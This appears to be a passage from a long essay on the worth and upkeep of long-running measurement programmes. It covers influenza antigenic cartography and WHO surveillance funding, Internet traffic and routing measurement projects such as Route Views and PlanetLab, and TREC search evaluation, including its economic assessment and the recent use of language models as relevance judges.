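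*Mapping the Antigenic and Genetic Evolution of Influenza Virus* (Derek Smith and colleagues, 2004) assembled haemagglutination inhibition results for H3N2 viruses from 1968 to 2003 and treated each result as a distance. Each unit of distance stands for one twofold dilution, so a serum lies three units from a virus if its titre against that virus is eight times lower than its highest titre. A computer then places all the viruses and sera on a map so that the distances between them fit the measurements as closely as possible. On this scale, the serum against A/Croatia lies more than three units from most of the K viruses in the table.

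The viruses fell into eleven clusters that followed one another in time. Their genes had changed fairly steadily, but the map showed jumps. *Predicting Influenza Antigenicity by Matrix Completion With Antigen and Antiserum Similarity* later found this difference with the same clusters. A small genetic change can evidently have a large antigenic effect.

The replacements were not very regular. Each cluster is named for a strain and its year, from Hong Kong 1968 to Fujian 2002, and by those years the gaps ranged from two to eight years and averaged 3.4. *A sequence-based machine learning model for predicting antigenic distance* extended the series to 2022 and found eleven more clusters, or about one every 1.7 years after 2002. Part of the apparent acceleration may come from the data, since the later period had 1,493 sequences and the earlier one 270, which let the model separate finer groups.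 The model also found only ten clusters where Smith's team had found eleven.

Other kinds of influenza fit the pattern more loosely. H1N1 also moved in jumps, but one of its clusters lasted from 1986 to 1998, according to *Computational Identification of Antigenicity-Associated Sites in the Hemagglutinin Protein*. Influenza B's clusters are less distinct. Even the H3N2 succession is not a simple line of descent, because two of its clusters were dead ends.

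Across versions of the virus, antigenic change seems to come in jumps, with new clusters displacing old ones. This pattern is an invariant in the sense defined earlier, though a weak one. It gives WHO good reason to look for a jump at every meeting, but nobody could have used it in February 2025 to predict subclade K.

The mapping method has transferred well. The Cambridge group still applies it to seasonal viruses for WHO's meetings, and *A vaccine central in A(H5) influenza antigenic space confers broad immunity* used it on bird influenza. That team tested 127 haemagglutinins from viruses collected between 1959 and 2022 against 33 ferret sera, then designed a vaccine antigen to sit near the centre of the resulting map. When it lacked a virus, it ordered a synthetic copy of the haemagglutinin gene.

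### Money and membership

The cost of the network is easier to estimate than its value. Manufacturers that use GISRS pay WHO $28 million a year for pandemic preparedness, according to WHO's *PIP Framework Partnership Contribution*. The 2011 agreement set this payment at half the network's running costs, which implies a total of about $56 million a year. That estimate is old, and Saez (2017), in *World Health Assembly Topic*, reported that WHO thought the costs had probably risen since 2010. Saez also reported that none of the manufacturers' money went towards the running costs.

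No one seems to have published an estimate of what the surveillance is worth. Fan, Smitham and colleagues concluded in *Strategic Investment in Surveillance for Pandemic Preparedness* that the field needs to know more about both the costs and the effectiveness of monitoring respiratory infections. As a rough calculation, if better-matched vaccines prevented one in a thousand of the 290,000 yearly deaths in the lowest estimate, the network would cost about $190,000 per death prevented. If they prevented one in a hundred, it would cost about $19,000. Both figures leave out the cost of the vaccines and the benefit of early warning of a pandemic.

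The network lost part of its funding in 2025, when the United States, WHO's largest funder, cut off its money. The number of virus shipments fell, because WHO pays for them. Wenqing Zhang, who heads WHO's work on respiratory threats, said in February 2026 that the laboratories had since made up the loss and that the number of viruses shared had increased. High-income countries now often pay for their own shipments, which lets WHO spend its money on poorer countries. Dan Jernigan, who led the CDC's infectious-disease centre until 2025, told NPR that this "does not mean things are back to normal".

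The United States formally left WHO in January 2026, but American scientists stayed in the network. CDC staff joined the February meeting by video. WHO's list of advisers still included the directors of its collaborating centres in Atlanta and Memphis, and one of the recommended B strains came from Pennsylvania. WHO held the next meeting in September and on the 25th announced the strains for the southern winter of 2027, according to its *Recommendations announced for influenza vaccine composition* (2026).

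Data sharing had problems before this. The WHO secretariat that runs the 2011 agreement studied why some countries had sent fewer viruses with pandemic potential. According to Saez, it found that some sent genetic sequences instead and that politics could delay sharing or make it incomplete. A sequence is enough to place a virus in the family tree, but a laboratory has to rebuild the virus's haemagglutinin from it before anyone can run the ferret test.

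### What repeated measurement buys

Each strain in the vaccine needs replacing every two to three years, according to *Universal Vaccines and Vaccine Platforms to Protect against Influenza Viruses*. If the average is two and a half years and replacements come at random, the obsolescence rate δ is 0.4 a year. By the formula given earlier, with a discount rate of 5 percent, a strain chosen once and never reviewed is worth 2.2 years of benefit, compared with 20 for a virus that never changed. Reviewing the strain is worthwhile if the yearly cost is less than 89 percent of the yearly benefit. The cost is very probably far lower, since manufacturers have to make fresh doses every year.

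Surveillance can do little about the manufacturing lag. Ten months passed between the February 2025 decision and the December peak. At a rate of 0.4 a year, about 28 percent of strains would be out of date after ten months, however carefully the laboratories had chosen them. Forecasts may reduce that share somewhat. Otherwise the remedy is faster production, for instance of vaccines made directly from a gene sequence.

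Measurements are also useful when they find no change. Such findings allowed WHO to keep two of the three vaccine strains in February 2025, though a year later it had to replace all three. No laboratory has confirmed a circulating case of the B/Yamagata lineage since March 2020, and the 2026–27 recommendation no longer includes it. Health authorities could drop it only because laboratories had kept looking for it.

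Old results also remain useful for comparison, as the early Sloan spectrum of the fading quasar did. Smith's team could put 35 years of viruses on one map because laboratories had run the same test throughout. If the laboratories had switched to a better test in 1990 without running both for a while, the viruses from before and after the switch would be on separate maps, with no way to connect them.

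## Internet measurement

The Internet's size, its uses and the software that carries its data all change, and engineers redesign parts of it in response to their measurements. Researchers have studied it since the early 1990s with shared recordings, simulators and networks of measuring machines. One of these projects has run for more than thirty years, and another closed after eighteen.

Computers on the Internet send data in packets, which machines called routers pass from link to link towards their destination. A router that receives packets faster than it can send them on holds the excess in a buffer, and drops packets when the buffer is full. Thousands of organisations run parts of the network with different equipment and policies, so nobody can predict from a plan how the whole will behave. Engineers therefore often use simulations to test changes to the rules for sending data.

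In *Why We Don't Know How to Simulate the Internet* (1997), Paxson and Floyd, who helped to develop a widely used simulator, called the Internet "an immense moving target" and explained why simulations of it are hard to trust. They updated the argument with later data in *Difficulties in Simulating the Internet* (Floyd and Paxson, 2001).

### How far the target moved

The median file transfer at LBNL was 4,500 bytes in October 1992, measured over 60,000 transfers, and 2,100 bytes five months later, measured over 80,000. The first median had looked like a safe basis for prediction because the sample was large and a few enormous files barely affect a median. Floyd and Paxson repeated the measurement in later years.

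| Date | Median file transfer at LBNL |
|---|---|
| October 1992 | 4,500 bytes |
| March 1993 | 2,100 bytes |
| March 1998 | 10,900 bytes |
| About December 1998 | 5,600 bytes |
| About December 1999 | 10,900 bytes |
| Mid-2000 | 62,000 bytes |
| Late 2000 | 10,000 bytes |

These numbers show no steady trend. The March 1998 figure was about twice the actual value nine months later, accurate again a year after that, and then far too low. The formula given earlier, in which a result loses usefulness at a constant rate, does not describe this well, because an old median was unreliable whatever its age.

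The Web was almost unknown at the laboratory until late 1992. Web traffic there then doubled every six weeks for two years, according to the 1997 paper, or every seven to eight weeks, according to the 2001 version. Over two years, doubling every six weeks multiplies traffic about 165,000 times, and doubling every eight weeks multiplies it about 8,000 times. Either way, a forecast made in 1992 was useless by 1994. The MBone, a system for sending audio and video to many recipients at once, did not exist in January 1992. Three years later it carried 40 percent of LBNL's data and more than half of another laboratory's, but by December 1997 its share at LBNL had fallen to 12 percent.

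Steady growth caused less trouble than these sudden changes in use. Traffic on the USENET bulletin boards had grown by about 80 percent a year since 1984, and that trend was easy to extrapolate. Floyd and Paxson wrote that fast but predictable change in a single respect would not be such a problem.

They gave an example of research that became outdated as the Internet changed. Most senders follow a set of rules called TCP, and in the late 1990s most traffic used a version called Reno, which performed poorly when the network dropped several packets close together. Some researchers proposed changes to routers to compensate. But computers were already moving to newer versions of TCP that dealt with such losses differently, and by the time anyone could have installed the new routers, Reno would no longer have been the problem. The lag before use was therefore longer than the result's useful life.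 Unpredictable change, they warned, could "make our research obsolete before we have even finished it". They contrasted this with particle physics, where researchers can presume that the underlying structure of reality will not change radically while they work.

### Why a recording cannot be replayed

A trace is a recording of the packets that cross a link, with the time of each one. Paxson and Floyd explained why feeding many traces into a simulation of a new router gives wrong answers, even though the traces contain real traffic with all its oddities.

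A computer using TCP sends more slowly when it detects congestion, so the timing of packets in a trace depends on conditions along the whole route when the trace was recorded. Packets may arrive slowly at a fast, empty link because of congestion several networks away, and a trace from that link doesn't show the cause. When the trace is replayed in a simulated network, the packets keep their original timing, whereas a real sender would speed up if the simulated network had no congestion and slow down if it were more congested than the original. Floyd and Paxson called the problem insidious, because the simulation still produces plausible results.

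They proposed recording how many bytes a person's computer needs to fetch, and in what pattern of requests and replies, instead. These mostly do not depend on how busy the network is, so a simulation can start from them and recalculate the packet timing under new conditions. A fixed record of a changing network can therefore stay useful longer if it describes what the senders were trying to do. But in some cases congestion also affects the amount of data sent, because people give up on a remote login when the network is slow and some video programs send a less detailed picture.

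### Regularities in the traffic

The first of the two remedies in the 1997 paper was to look for invariants and build simulations around them. Floyd and Paxson insisted on finding the invariants through measurement, because measurements had often contradicted regularities derived from theory.

Their best-known candidate concerns how bursty traffic is. Telephone engineers had long used the Poisson process, in which events occur independently at some average rate. If packets arrived this way, traffic would look smooth over long periods, because busy and quiet moments would average out. Measurements in the 1990s showed that it stays bursty on scales from fractions of a second to many minutes. Researchers call this long-range dependence and measure it with the Hurst parameter, *H*. Averaging traffic over windows of length *T* shrinks the typical fluctuation in proportion to T^(H−1). For a Poisson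 process *H* is 0.5, so windows a hundred times longer cut the fluctuations to a tenth. With *H* at 0.9, they fall only to about 63 percent. In principle, this makes router buffers much less effective, since a long burst can fill them anyway.

Some researchers argued that this burstiness would fade as the Internet grew, because the sum of many independent connections should look smooth. According to *A critical look at power law modelling of the Internet* (2009), one study found that long-range dependence persists but weakens as the number of connections grows, while other work found that neither the load nor the number of connections affects it.

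*Scaling in Internet Traffic* (Fontugne, Abry and colleagues, 2017) tested the claim on MAWI, a public Japanese archive that has stored fifteen minutes of traffic a day since 2001. The study used 1,176 recordings from 2001 to 2014, taken from a network that connects Japanese universities and research institutes to the Internet. Attacks, faults or experiments distorted the figures almost every day. The worst case was the Sasser worm, which produced 68 percent of all packets at its peak. The team therefore split each recording into sixteen parts by sender's address, so that an anomaly would mostly affect only a few of them, and took the median across the parts.

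The median values of *H* were about 0.86 until mid-2006, when the network moved to a link with ten times the capacity, and about 0.94 afterwards. Without the splitting, the estimates jumped so much from day to day that an analyst would have mistaken a stable property for a changing one. The evidence comes from one network at one time of day, and the method worked less well in 2004 and 2005, when worm traffic was so heavy that the median no longer filtered it out.

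Other researchers caused some of the distortion. From September 2011, Trinocular, an experimental system for detecting network outages, sent so many probes that they visibly altered the Japanese recordings. Because it probed mostly during the Japanese night, it created an apparent daily cycle in the traffic statistics.

Heavy-tailed distributions, another candidate, help to explain why the burstiness lasted. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the share of items larger than *x* falls only as x^(−α), with α below 2, so very large items are rare but carry much of the total. Paxson and Floyd listed evidence for heavy tails in file sizes, Web items, compressed video frames and bursts of network activity. Mathematicians had shown that if sizes are heavy-tailed, the combined traffic should have long-range dependence with *H* = (3 − α)/2. In a three-day recording from June 2013, Fontugne and colleagues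 measured α at 1.19. At that value, about one in fifteen of the connections above any large size is more than ten times that size. The formula gives an *H* of 0.905, and they measured 0.90. Knowing the cause gives a better reason to expect the pattern to continue than fourteen years of data alone, as long as people keep transferring a few enormous files among many small ones.

The evidence is thinner for the other proposals. Paxson and Floyd suggested that the sizes of most connections are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The very largest connections follow the heavy tail instead. Even in the original data the fit was sometimes poor, because connections varied so much between sites and over time. Alasmar (2020), in *Internet Traffic Volumes Are Not Gaussian -- They Are Log-Normal*, found that log-normal curves fitted traffic from many networks over eighteen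 years better than bell curves did. But that study measured traffic per unit of time, not connection sizes, so it supports the proposal only indirectly. A log-normal curve can also have any median, so the shape could have held at LBNL while the median moved between 2,100 and 62,000 bytes.

The start times of user sessions, such as remote logins, seemed to follow a Poisson process if the average rate was allowed to vary from hour to hour. The connections within a session did not start this way. The evidence Floyd and Paxson cited dates from the 1990s, and the rule may fit less well where programs start the sessions instead of people. Peter Danzig and colleagues found in 1992 that the gaps between packets from a person typing have the same distribution everywhere, and Paxson and Floyd confirmed it in 1995. This may still be true, since it depends on how people type. But the Web dominated the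 Japanese traffic, so the pattern would describe only a small part of what that network carries.

The 2001 paper added daily patterns of use and the minimum delay that distance imposes. New York is 5,850 kilometres from Paris, so a signal can't make the round trip in less than about 40 milliseconds.

Whether an invariant holds can depend on the kind of site measured. In the 1990s Martin Arlitt and Carey Williamson proposed ten invariants for the requests that Web servers receive. *Web Workload Characterization* retested them ten years later and found that most still held, despite rapid growth in traffic. *Revisiting Web Server Workload Invariants in the Context of Scientific Web Sites* found that only three of the ten held unchanged on scientific sites.

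### Simulating many Internets

The other remedy was to simulate many possible networks, because a single simulation can show that a design fails but not that it works. Paxson and Floyd advised researchers to change one condition at a time, such as congestion or the mix of traffic, and to vary it by factors of ten or more, since many properties of the Internet span several orders of magnitude.

Many researchers used the *ns* simulator for this. It began at LBNL and the University of California, Berkeley, which developed it further with the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute and Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. It simulates links, routers, several versions of TCP and applications such as the Web. Researchers contributed code for new protocols, so its users shared the work of keeping it up to date. Floyd and Paxson also saw a danger in sharing a simulator,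 because a bug or a bad assumption in it can skew everyone's results in the same way.

In *Internet Research Needs Better Models*, Floyd and Kohler (2002) showed how much a simulation's results depend on its assumptions. They simulated a router that begins dropping packets before its buffer is full. When all the traffic consisted of long transfers with the same round-trip time of 240 milliseconds, the length of the packet queue swung sharply. The swings were smaller with a range of round-trip times or with mostly Web traffic. They conjectured that, by choosing the conditions, "you can prove anything with simulations!" They could check the round-trip times and transfer sizes against measurements, but nobody knew what level of congestion was typical. A simulator can easily be adapted when the Internet changes, but researchers still have to measure the changed Internet to know what to simulate.

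### Thirty years of routing tables

The Internet consists of separately run networks. Each uses a standard called the Border Gateway Protocol to announce to its neighbours which blocks of addresses it can reach and through which other networks. It builds its own routing table from its neighbours' announcements, so no table shows the whole Internet.

Route Views, a University of Oregon project, connects to many networks as if it were one of their neighbours and stores the routes they announce. According to the Center for Applied Internet Data Analysis (CAIDA), it started in 1995 with a single collector and has kept an archive since 1997. *The RouteViews Project* (Paeps 2026) reports that it had more than 40 collectors around the world by June 2026. *The Internet Routing Table* (Smith) gives the archive's compressed size as 50 terabytes.

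The data are free to everyone. According to APNIC's *All the new things* (2026), network operators use them to find faults and spot hijacks, in which one network announces another's addresses and so diverts its traffic. Researchers use them to follow the Internet's changing structure and the spread of new security measures.

An archive like this can gain value with age, even though a routing table from 1998 is useless as a guide to today's routes. Routers overwrite their tables as routes change, so nobody can collect the 1998 table again. If the Protein Data Bank lost a structure, a laboratory could solve it again for perhaps $100,000, but no amount of money would recover a lost week of routing data. Old tables also gain uses as the series grows. An analyst who sees a suspicious announcement can check which network used to announce those addresses, and someone with a new way of detecting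 hijacks can try it on incidents from twenty years ago. One table from each year from 1997 to 2026 allows 435 comparisons between two years. Another table would add thirty, whereas the second table added only one. Most of these comparisons would interest nobody, but their growing number shows why another year of data can be more valuable to a long series than to a short one.

The early data need careful handling because the method has changed too. Each new collector records routes that the older ones missed, so a count of all the connections between networks in the archive would have risen even if the Internet had not changed. Measuring growth requires comparing the same viewpoints throughout.

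Route Views, which the Network Startup Resource Center at the University of Oregon runs, has several sources of funding. Organisations donate money and equipment, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) supports it through grants with CAIDA. Berkeley Lab's *Route Views Project* describes an agreement that committed $129,692 from the US Department of Energy to the laboratory for joint work. *Routing Operations Observational Technology*, by claffy and Wallace, proposes CAIDA's newest routing project, which covers the networks that serve universities and research institutes. The NSF is funding that project from October 2025 to September 2028, a short period for data whose value depends on uninterrupted collection.

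Route Views mostly listens, while other projects send out test packets and time the replies. *PacketLab*, by Levchenko, Dhamdhere and colleagues, lists CAIDA's Archipelago, which uses dedicated servers, and RIPE Atlas, which the regional Internet registry for Europe and the Middle East runs using small hardware probes. The paper points out that such platforms are expensive to deploy and maintain, and that each has its own interface, so researchers have to rewrite an experiment to move it to another. Route Views avoids some of these problems because its collectors use the same protocol as the networks they watch, and new networks will use it too. Storing old results also takes money and work. Kisteleki describes how RIPE Atlas moved its historical results to cheaper storage in 2024, which took several months of copying, compressing and checking that nothing was missing.

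### Measurement Lab and PlanetLab

Measurement Lab tests the speed and quality of people's Internet connections. PlanetLab, Google and the Open Technology Institute announced it in January 2009. According to PlanetLab's own history, by April 2018 Measurement Lab had 600 servers around the world and was answering more than 20,000 queries a day from people who asked Google how fast their connection was.

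By then Measurement Lab (M-Lab) was running badly outdated software. Its servers used a customised version of Linux 2.6.32, and M-Lab gave two reasons for this in a plan for modernising the platform. It let several experiments share one machine using a method from PlanetLab that the developers of Linux had declined to adopt. Its tests also watched connections from inside using Web100, an add-on that nobody was developing any more. The team had to rewrite the tests to work without Web100 before it could install a newer Linux, and it needed the newer Linux before it could change how experiments shared machines. It was also replacing servers and switches at sites around the world. Some of this work began in 2015 and 2016, and the move to the modernised platform was complete in November 2019.

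Some of the work kept up with changes in the Internet, since the new Linux let Measurement Lab support a newer version of TCP called BBR, but most of it was necessary because the infrastructure had aged. Before the switch, the team confirmed that the replacement for Web100 gave equivalent measurements. According to M-Lab's *The Platform Has Landed*, the new platform then ran backward-compatible tests alongside new ones. Influenza laboratories would need the same kind of overlap if they changed their antibody test.

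Much of that software came from PlanetLab, a shared testbed. In March 2002 thirty computer scientists met at Intel's laboratory in Berkeley because they had no way to try out programs that run in many places at once. Intel paid for the first 100 machines. Universities then hosted servers, and in return their researchers could run experiments on a small share of every machine in the network. At its peak PlanetLab had 1,353 servers at 717 sites in 48 countries. Its best-known experiment was a free service by Michael Freedman, then a graduate student, which kept copies of websites on many servers so that a sudden surge of visitors would not crash the sites. *How a band of engineers anticipated the cloud and remade the internet* (Schwarz, 2026) reports that thousands of people used it to share videos of the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004.

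The American network closed at the end of May 2020, after its last major group of users, Measurement Lab, had moved elsewhere (Systems Approach, *It's Been a Fun Ride*, 2020). The number of sites with working servers had been falling since 2011, according to Vermeulen, Ljuma and colleagues in *Internet measurements on EdgeNet*. Researchers maintained their machines while they needed the testbed for their own work, but afterwards no longer had the resources to do so.

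Vermeulen and colleagues also tried to install a new route-mapping tool they had published in 2018. The original PlanetLab's operating systems were too old to compile it. On PlanetLab Europe, a sister network, it worked on 25 of the 40 available servers. On EdgeNet, a newer testbed, they prepared the software in a few minutes and had it running on 29 machines a few minutes later. They operate both PlanetLab Europe and EdgeNet, so they had reason to favour the new system, but the compiling problem is easy to check.

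The formula for upkeep given earlier assumes that whoever pays for it also receives the benefit. At PlanetLab, each host paid for its own machines, but researchers everywhere benefited. A host whose project had ended had little reason to keep paying, even if upkeep was still worthwhile for the users as a whole. By then researchers could also rent computers around the world from commercial cloud companies, which probably reduced the benefit of PlanetLab.

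PlanetLab Europe stayed open and moved its users to EdgeNet, its third underlying system. In April 2026 it retired its old website and sent users to a successor called PlanetLab V3.

These projects mostly measure their worth by how much people use them. PlanetLab reports that more than 9,000 researchers used it, and by March 2008 its bibliography listed more than 180 academic papers. The NSF's 2003 grant of $4.5 million works out at about $500 per researcher, but that leaves out the servers, the staff and all other funding. A count of users also doesn't show how many could have done their research without the testbed. Larry Peterson, who led PlanetLab, thinks the papers mattered less than the experience researchers took to companies such as Google, which is even harder to measure.

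In 2011 the US Federal Communications Commission announced that it was using Measurement Lab to help map the country's broadband. In 2014 a Measurement Lab study of the links between Internet providers helped clarify a dispute between those providers and Netflix. Both uses required current measurements of the Internet from a platform that was already running.

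## Search-engine evaluation at the Text REtrieval Conference

Developers keep rebuilding search engines, and the material the engines search changes too. The World Wide Web grew from 130 sites in 1992 to 600,000 by 1996. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested search systems at the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), held every year since 1992. Unlike influenza surveillance, TREC has a published estimate of its return on investment.

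The estimate comes from *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010), which the research institute RTI International prepared for NIST. According to the report, information retrieval (the study of how to match people's requests to documents) made little progress in the 1970s and 1980s because researchers had no large test collections and no common way to compare results. The largest widely used collection held about 12,000 documents. Gerard Salton of Cornell University had developed statistical methods for indexing and ranking documents automatically, but in the late 1980s DIALOG, a company that sold online searches, would not adopt them because nobody had tried them at scale. In 1991 Donna Harman of NIST built a collection of about 750,000 documents for DARPA, the US military's research agency, and persuaded the agency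 to open it to everyone.

### How TREC scores a search system

A test collection consists of documents, topics, which TREC defines as statements of what somebody wants to find out, and judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. Entrants run their systems on the collection and return a ranked list of up to 1,000 documents for each topic. The approach comes from experiments that Cyril Cleverdon led at Cranfield, England, in the late 1950s. He scored indexing systems by recall, the share of all relevant documents that a system finds, and precision, the share of the documents it returns that are relevant.

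Measuring recall requires knowing every relevant document, but nobody can read 750,000 documents for each topic. In the 1970s Karen Spärck Jones of Cambridge University proposed pooling, which TREC later adopted. The organisers merge the top 100 documents from each system's list, remove the duplicates, and ask people to judge only what is left. For many tests NIST hires former intelligence analysts as judges. With 25 entrants, as in 1992, each submitting one list, the pool for a topic holds at most 2,500 documents, or a third of one percent of the collection. Scorers normally treat everything outside the pool as irrelevant, which is safe only if the systems are varied enough to find nearly all the relevant documents between them.

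A laboratory that built a pool by itself would judge only the documents its own system had found, and so would overrate that system. In *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC)*, a presentation on NIST's work, Voorhees says bias prevents any single organisation from building test sets of the same quality. The entrants share the cost of the collection, and its quality depends on their systems being different.

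Many of the tests use a score called mean average precision. Suppose three documents are relevant to a topic and a system ranks them first, third and tenth. Precision is 1/1 at the first, 2/3 at the second and 3/10 at the last, and these average 0.66. A relevant document that the system misses counts as zero. The final score is the average over all topics.

The documents and judgments remain available after each conference, so researchers can run later systems on earlier tests. Buckley, Singhal and Mitra ran successive years' systems on the 1992 collection and found that most had improved significantly by 1997. Their own system, which descended from Salton's, had improved by 20 to 25 percent a year. Voorhees reports that effectiveness doubled in the first six years, a slower rate of about 12 percent a year. Researchers could measure these gains because the test had stayed the same. They usually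 try a system on several collections to avoid tuning it too closely to one. TREC also forbids entrants to use their results in advertising.

### What users thought TREC was worth

Earlier studies of NIST programmes had asked researchers how much labour and material an innovation saved them. Rowe and colleagues tried this for TREC, but in early interviews many researchers could not say what they would have spent without TREC, because they would have chosen different research. The team turned to contingent valuation, which asks people directly what something is worth to them. Environmental economists use it to value things nobody sells, such as clean air.

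Each respondent said whether TREC had contributed at least a given sum of money to their organisation's research. The survey raised the sum after a yes and lowered it after a no. The first sum depended on the number of researchers and the years they had used TREC's resources. For a company with five researchers and ten years of use, it comes to about $3.9 million. That figure uses the $20,000 membership fee from the questionnaire. The formula in the main text has a fee ten times as high, which would make the first sum $5.7 million.

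The team sent the survey through the mailing lists of TREC and the main professional society for information retrieval. They received 404 responses and based the estimate on the 93 from people who said they worked for American organisations. The estimate compares what happened with a world in which neither NIST nor anyone else had set up such a programme.

Rowe and colleagues put the total investment from 1991 to 2009 at $29.0 million in 2009 dollars, most of it from NIST, DARPA and the intelligence agencies. (One passage gives $41.7 million, but the itemised table adds up to $29.0 million.) Participants' fees and travel came to about $1 million more. The respondents' valuations totalled $105 million. Extrapolating to American companies and universities that had not answered, in proportion to their research spending, raised the total to $153 million. At a discount rate of 7 percent a year,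 each dollar of cost returned $3.35 without the extrapolation and $5.07 with it.

These figures depend on some very uncertain answers. The opening sum in a bidding game is known to influence the final answer, as the team acknowledged, and here the opening sum was often in the millions. People who had gained little from TREC were less likely to be on its mailing list or to fill in the survey. A few companies also account for much of the total. Thirteen respondents from American search companies gave an average of $6.5 million, and one gave $27.6 million. If that answer was counted in full, it makes up about a quarter of all reported benefits, and without it the lower estimate of the return would be roughly $2.50 per dollar.

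The assumption that nobody would have replaced TREC also inflates the total. Rowe and colleagues thought that another agency might eventually have created something similar, though nobody was publicly discussing it in the early 1990s. If one had done so in 2000, only $59 million of the $153 million in benefits, the part up to 1999, would be due to TREC. The return per dollar would change little, because the replacement would presumably have cost about as much.

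The estimate also leaves out benefits to researchers abroad, students and everyone who uses a search engine, which makes it too low. Respondents guessed that better search engines let people find things on the web 215 percent faster in 2009 than in 1999, and attributed 32 percent of the improvement to TREC. If those guesses are right, TREC saved Americans up to 3.15 billion hours, but the team considered them too subjective to convert to dollars. The team also left out one cost, the time participants spent preparing their entries, partly because some respondents had probably subtracted it already.

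Evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's valuation is scarce. Link, Rowe and Wood (2011), in *Information about Information*, found that research organisations that use TREC's resources perform better at retrieval. All three had worked on the RTI assessment, and better laboratories may be more likely to take part.

### The decline after 1998

Rowe and colleagues also broke the estimate down by year. The table shows selected years, in millions of 2009 dollars, with the number of organisations that entered each conference.

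| Year | Investment | Benefits reported | Benefits after extrapolation | Organisations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1993 | 0.7 | 3.1 | 6.4 | 31 |
| 1998 | 1.7 | 9.3 | 14.0 | 56 |
| 2001 | 1.5 | 9.4 | 12.9 | 87 |
| 2005 | 2.1 | 6.6 | 8.7 | 117 |
| 2008 | 2.0 | 6.4 | 8.5 | 56 |
| 2009 | 1.7 | 6.4 | 8.5 | not listed |

Extrapolated benefits peaked in 1998 and had fallen 40 percent by 2009, while spending stayed roughly level. Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, had written that TREC "revitalized research on information retrieval", but he told the RTI team that its influence on web search had weakened from the early 2000s, when search companies' collections outgrew TREC's. That may explain the fall in benefits. By about 2008, popular search engines claimed to index 20 billion pages or more.

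The breakdown by type of user fits his account. Benefits to companies fell from $12.9 million in 1998 to $6.7 million in 2009, while benefits to universities and government laboratories rose from $1.1 million to $1.8 million. A company with its own copy of the web needs a public collection less than a university does.

The yearly figures are too weak to prove it, though. About half of the fall in companies' benefits comes from the extrapolation to firms that did not answer. The benefits that companies did report rose from $3.3 million in 1997 to $8.6 million in 1998, then fell from $8.7 million in 2001 to $6.0 million in 2002. Only 28 respondents worked for companies, so one or two large firms could have caused both changes. Respondents also gave a single value for all their years of use, which the team had to spread over time. Rowe and colleagues attributed the high benefits of the late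 1990s to the growth of personal computing and the Internet, but they did not test this explanation or Varian's.

At the end of the period, TREC was still worth far more than it cost. Spending in 2009 was about a fifth of that year's extrapolated benefit. By the formula given earlier, upkeep is worthwhile at up to 58 percent of the yearly benefit, even for results with a ten-year half-life. Survey respondents valued TREC's services over the following year at $5.2 million, or $7 million with extrapolation.

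### Closing old tracks and opening new ones

TREC organises its tests into tracks, each with its own task, documents and scoring. It began with two tracks, Ad Hoc and Routing. In the Ad Hoc track, systems ran new queries against a fixed set of documents, and in the Routing track they filtered a stream of new documents for those relevant to a standing query. TREC had closed both by 2000, but the Ad Hoc collections stayed in use. About ten years after that track's last round, 77 percent of the survey's respondents who had used its resources called them very important to their research.

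New tracks often needed new kinds of data and scoring. For the spam track, the organisers needed real e-mail, which privacy law made hard to obtain, so they used messages released during the investigation of the energy company Enron. For the video track, they posted hard drives to participants because the files were so large. The question-answering track scored systems by how high they ranked a correct answer. For web search, TREC ran the Very Large Corpus, Web and Terabyte tracks, which used larger and larger collections. Universities supplied many of the new collections, including a set of blogs from Glasgow and a 2009 web collection from Carnegie Mellon.

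Some tracks were much more useful than others. Of the respondents who had used the web track, 74 percent considered it very important to their research, compared with 16 percent for the spam track. The video track became a separate conference in 2003. A track on searching legal records had an effect outside research. A US judge wrote that following the best practices the track was expected to identify would support a claim to have searched electronic records reasonably.

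A new track replaces the documents and judgments but usually keeps the general method of common topics, human judgments and published scores. The fixed records (the documents and judgments) went out of date faster than the standard (the method). The method also spread beyond TREC. In the RTI survey, 71 percent of the American respondents had used TREC's evaluation methods on collections from elsewhere.

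TREC decides each year which tracks to continue. For 2027, it requires every existing track to reapply, and warns that the committee will generally have to end one track to make room for another (TREC, 2026). This gives TREC a regular chance to drop tests that few people still need.

Changing collections makes it harder to compare results over time. The video search task used one collection from 2016 to 2018, another from 2019 to 2021, and a third from 2022. According to NIST's *Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) 2025*, the organisers added new queries each year from 2022 but also kept a common set to measure progress to 2025. This takes less work than the overlapping tests Measurement Lab ran when it replaced its platform, but it tracks progress only within one collection.

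### Systems that write answers

Search systems increasingly use language models, AI programs trained on large amounts of text, to write an answer instead of listing documents. This makes it harder for TREC to reuse its judgments. When two systems return the same document, one judgment covers both, and it will also cover a system built ten years later that returns that document. Two systems will rarely write the same answer, so somebody has to judge each answer separately.

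TREC has kept part of the old arrangement in its track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for relevant passages and then writes an answer from them. According to the TREC RAG Track, entrants can do a retrieval task, write answers from passages that the organisers supply, or do both steps with their own methods. Those who do both must still link their output to one fixed collection of passages, so that others can check and compare the results.

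The 34th conference took place online on 11 and 12 December 2025 (Soboroff and Awad, 2026, *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference (TREC 2025)*). TREC's *Call for Participation* for 2026 lists seven tracks, three of them new. In one new track, systems follow a subject through each day's documents for an expert user, much as in the old Routing track. Another tests programs that simulate people searching, which could replace expensive studies of real users. In a continuing track, systems choose which of a large set of language models are best able to answer a given query. TREC has also taken back its conference on video, which had been separate for more than twenty years.

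Human judgment is a large part of the cost of keeping these tests current, and many researchers want language models to do it instead. They usually use Kendall's tau to compare how human and machine judgments rank search systems. Tau is 1 when the rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites values of 0.8 and higher. At 0.8, human and machine judges put nine out of ten pairs of systems in the same order. *The Effect of Document Summarization on LLM-Based Relevance Judgments* (2025) adds that language models are often more consistent with themselves than human judges are.

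But the agreement may hide a systematic difference. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) reports that, on TREC data from 2019 to 2021, people marked over 13 percent more documents as irrelevant than a language-model judge did. This difference hardly affects the ranking of systems if the judge is equally lenient towards all of them. If it is more lenient towards some, such as those that use a similar model, the ranking will be wrong, and nobody would find out without human judgments to compare.

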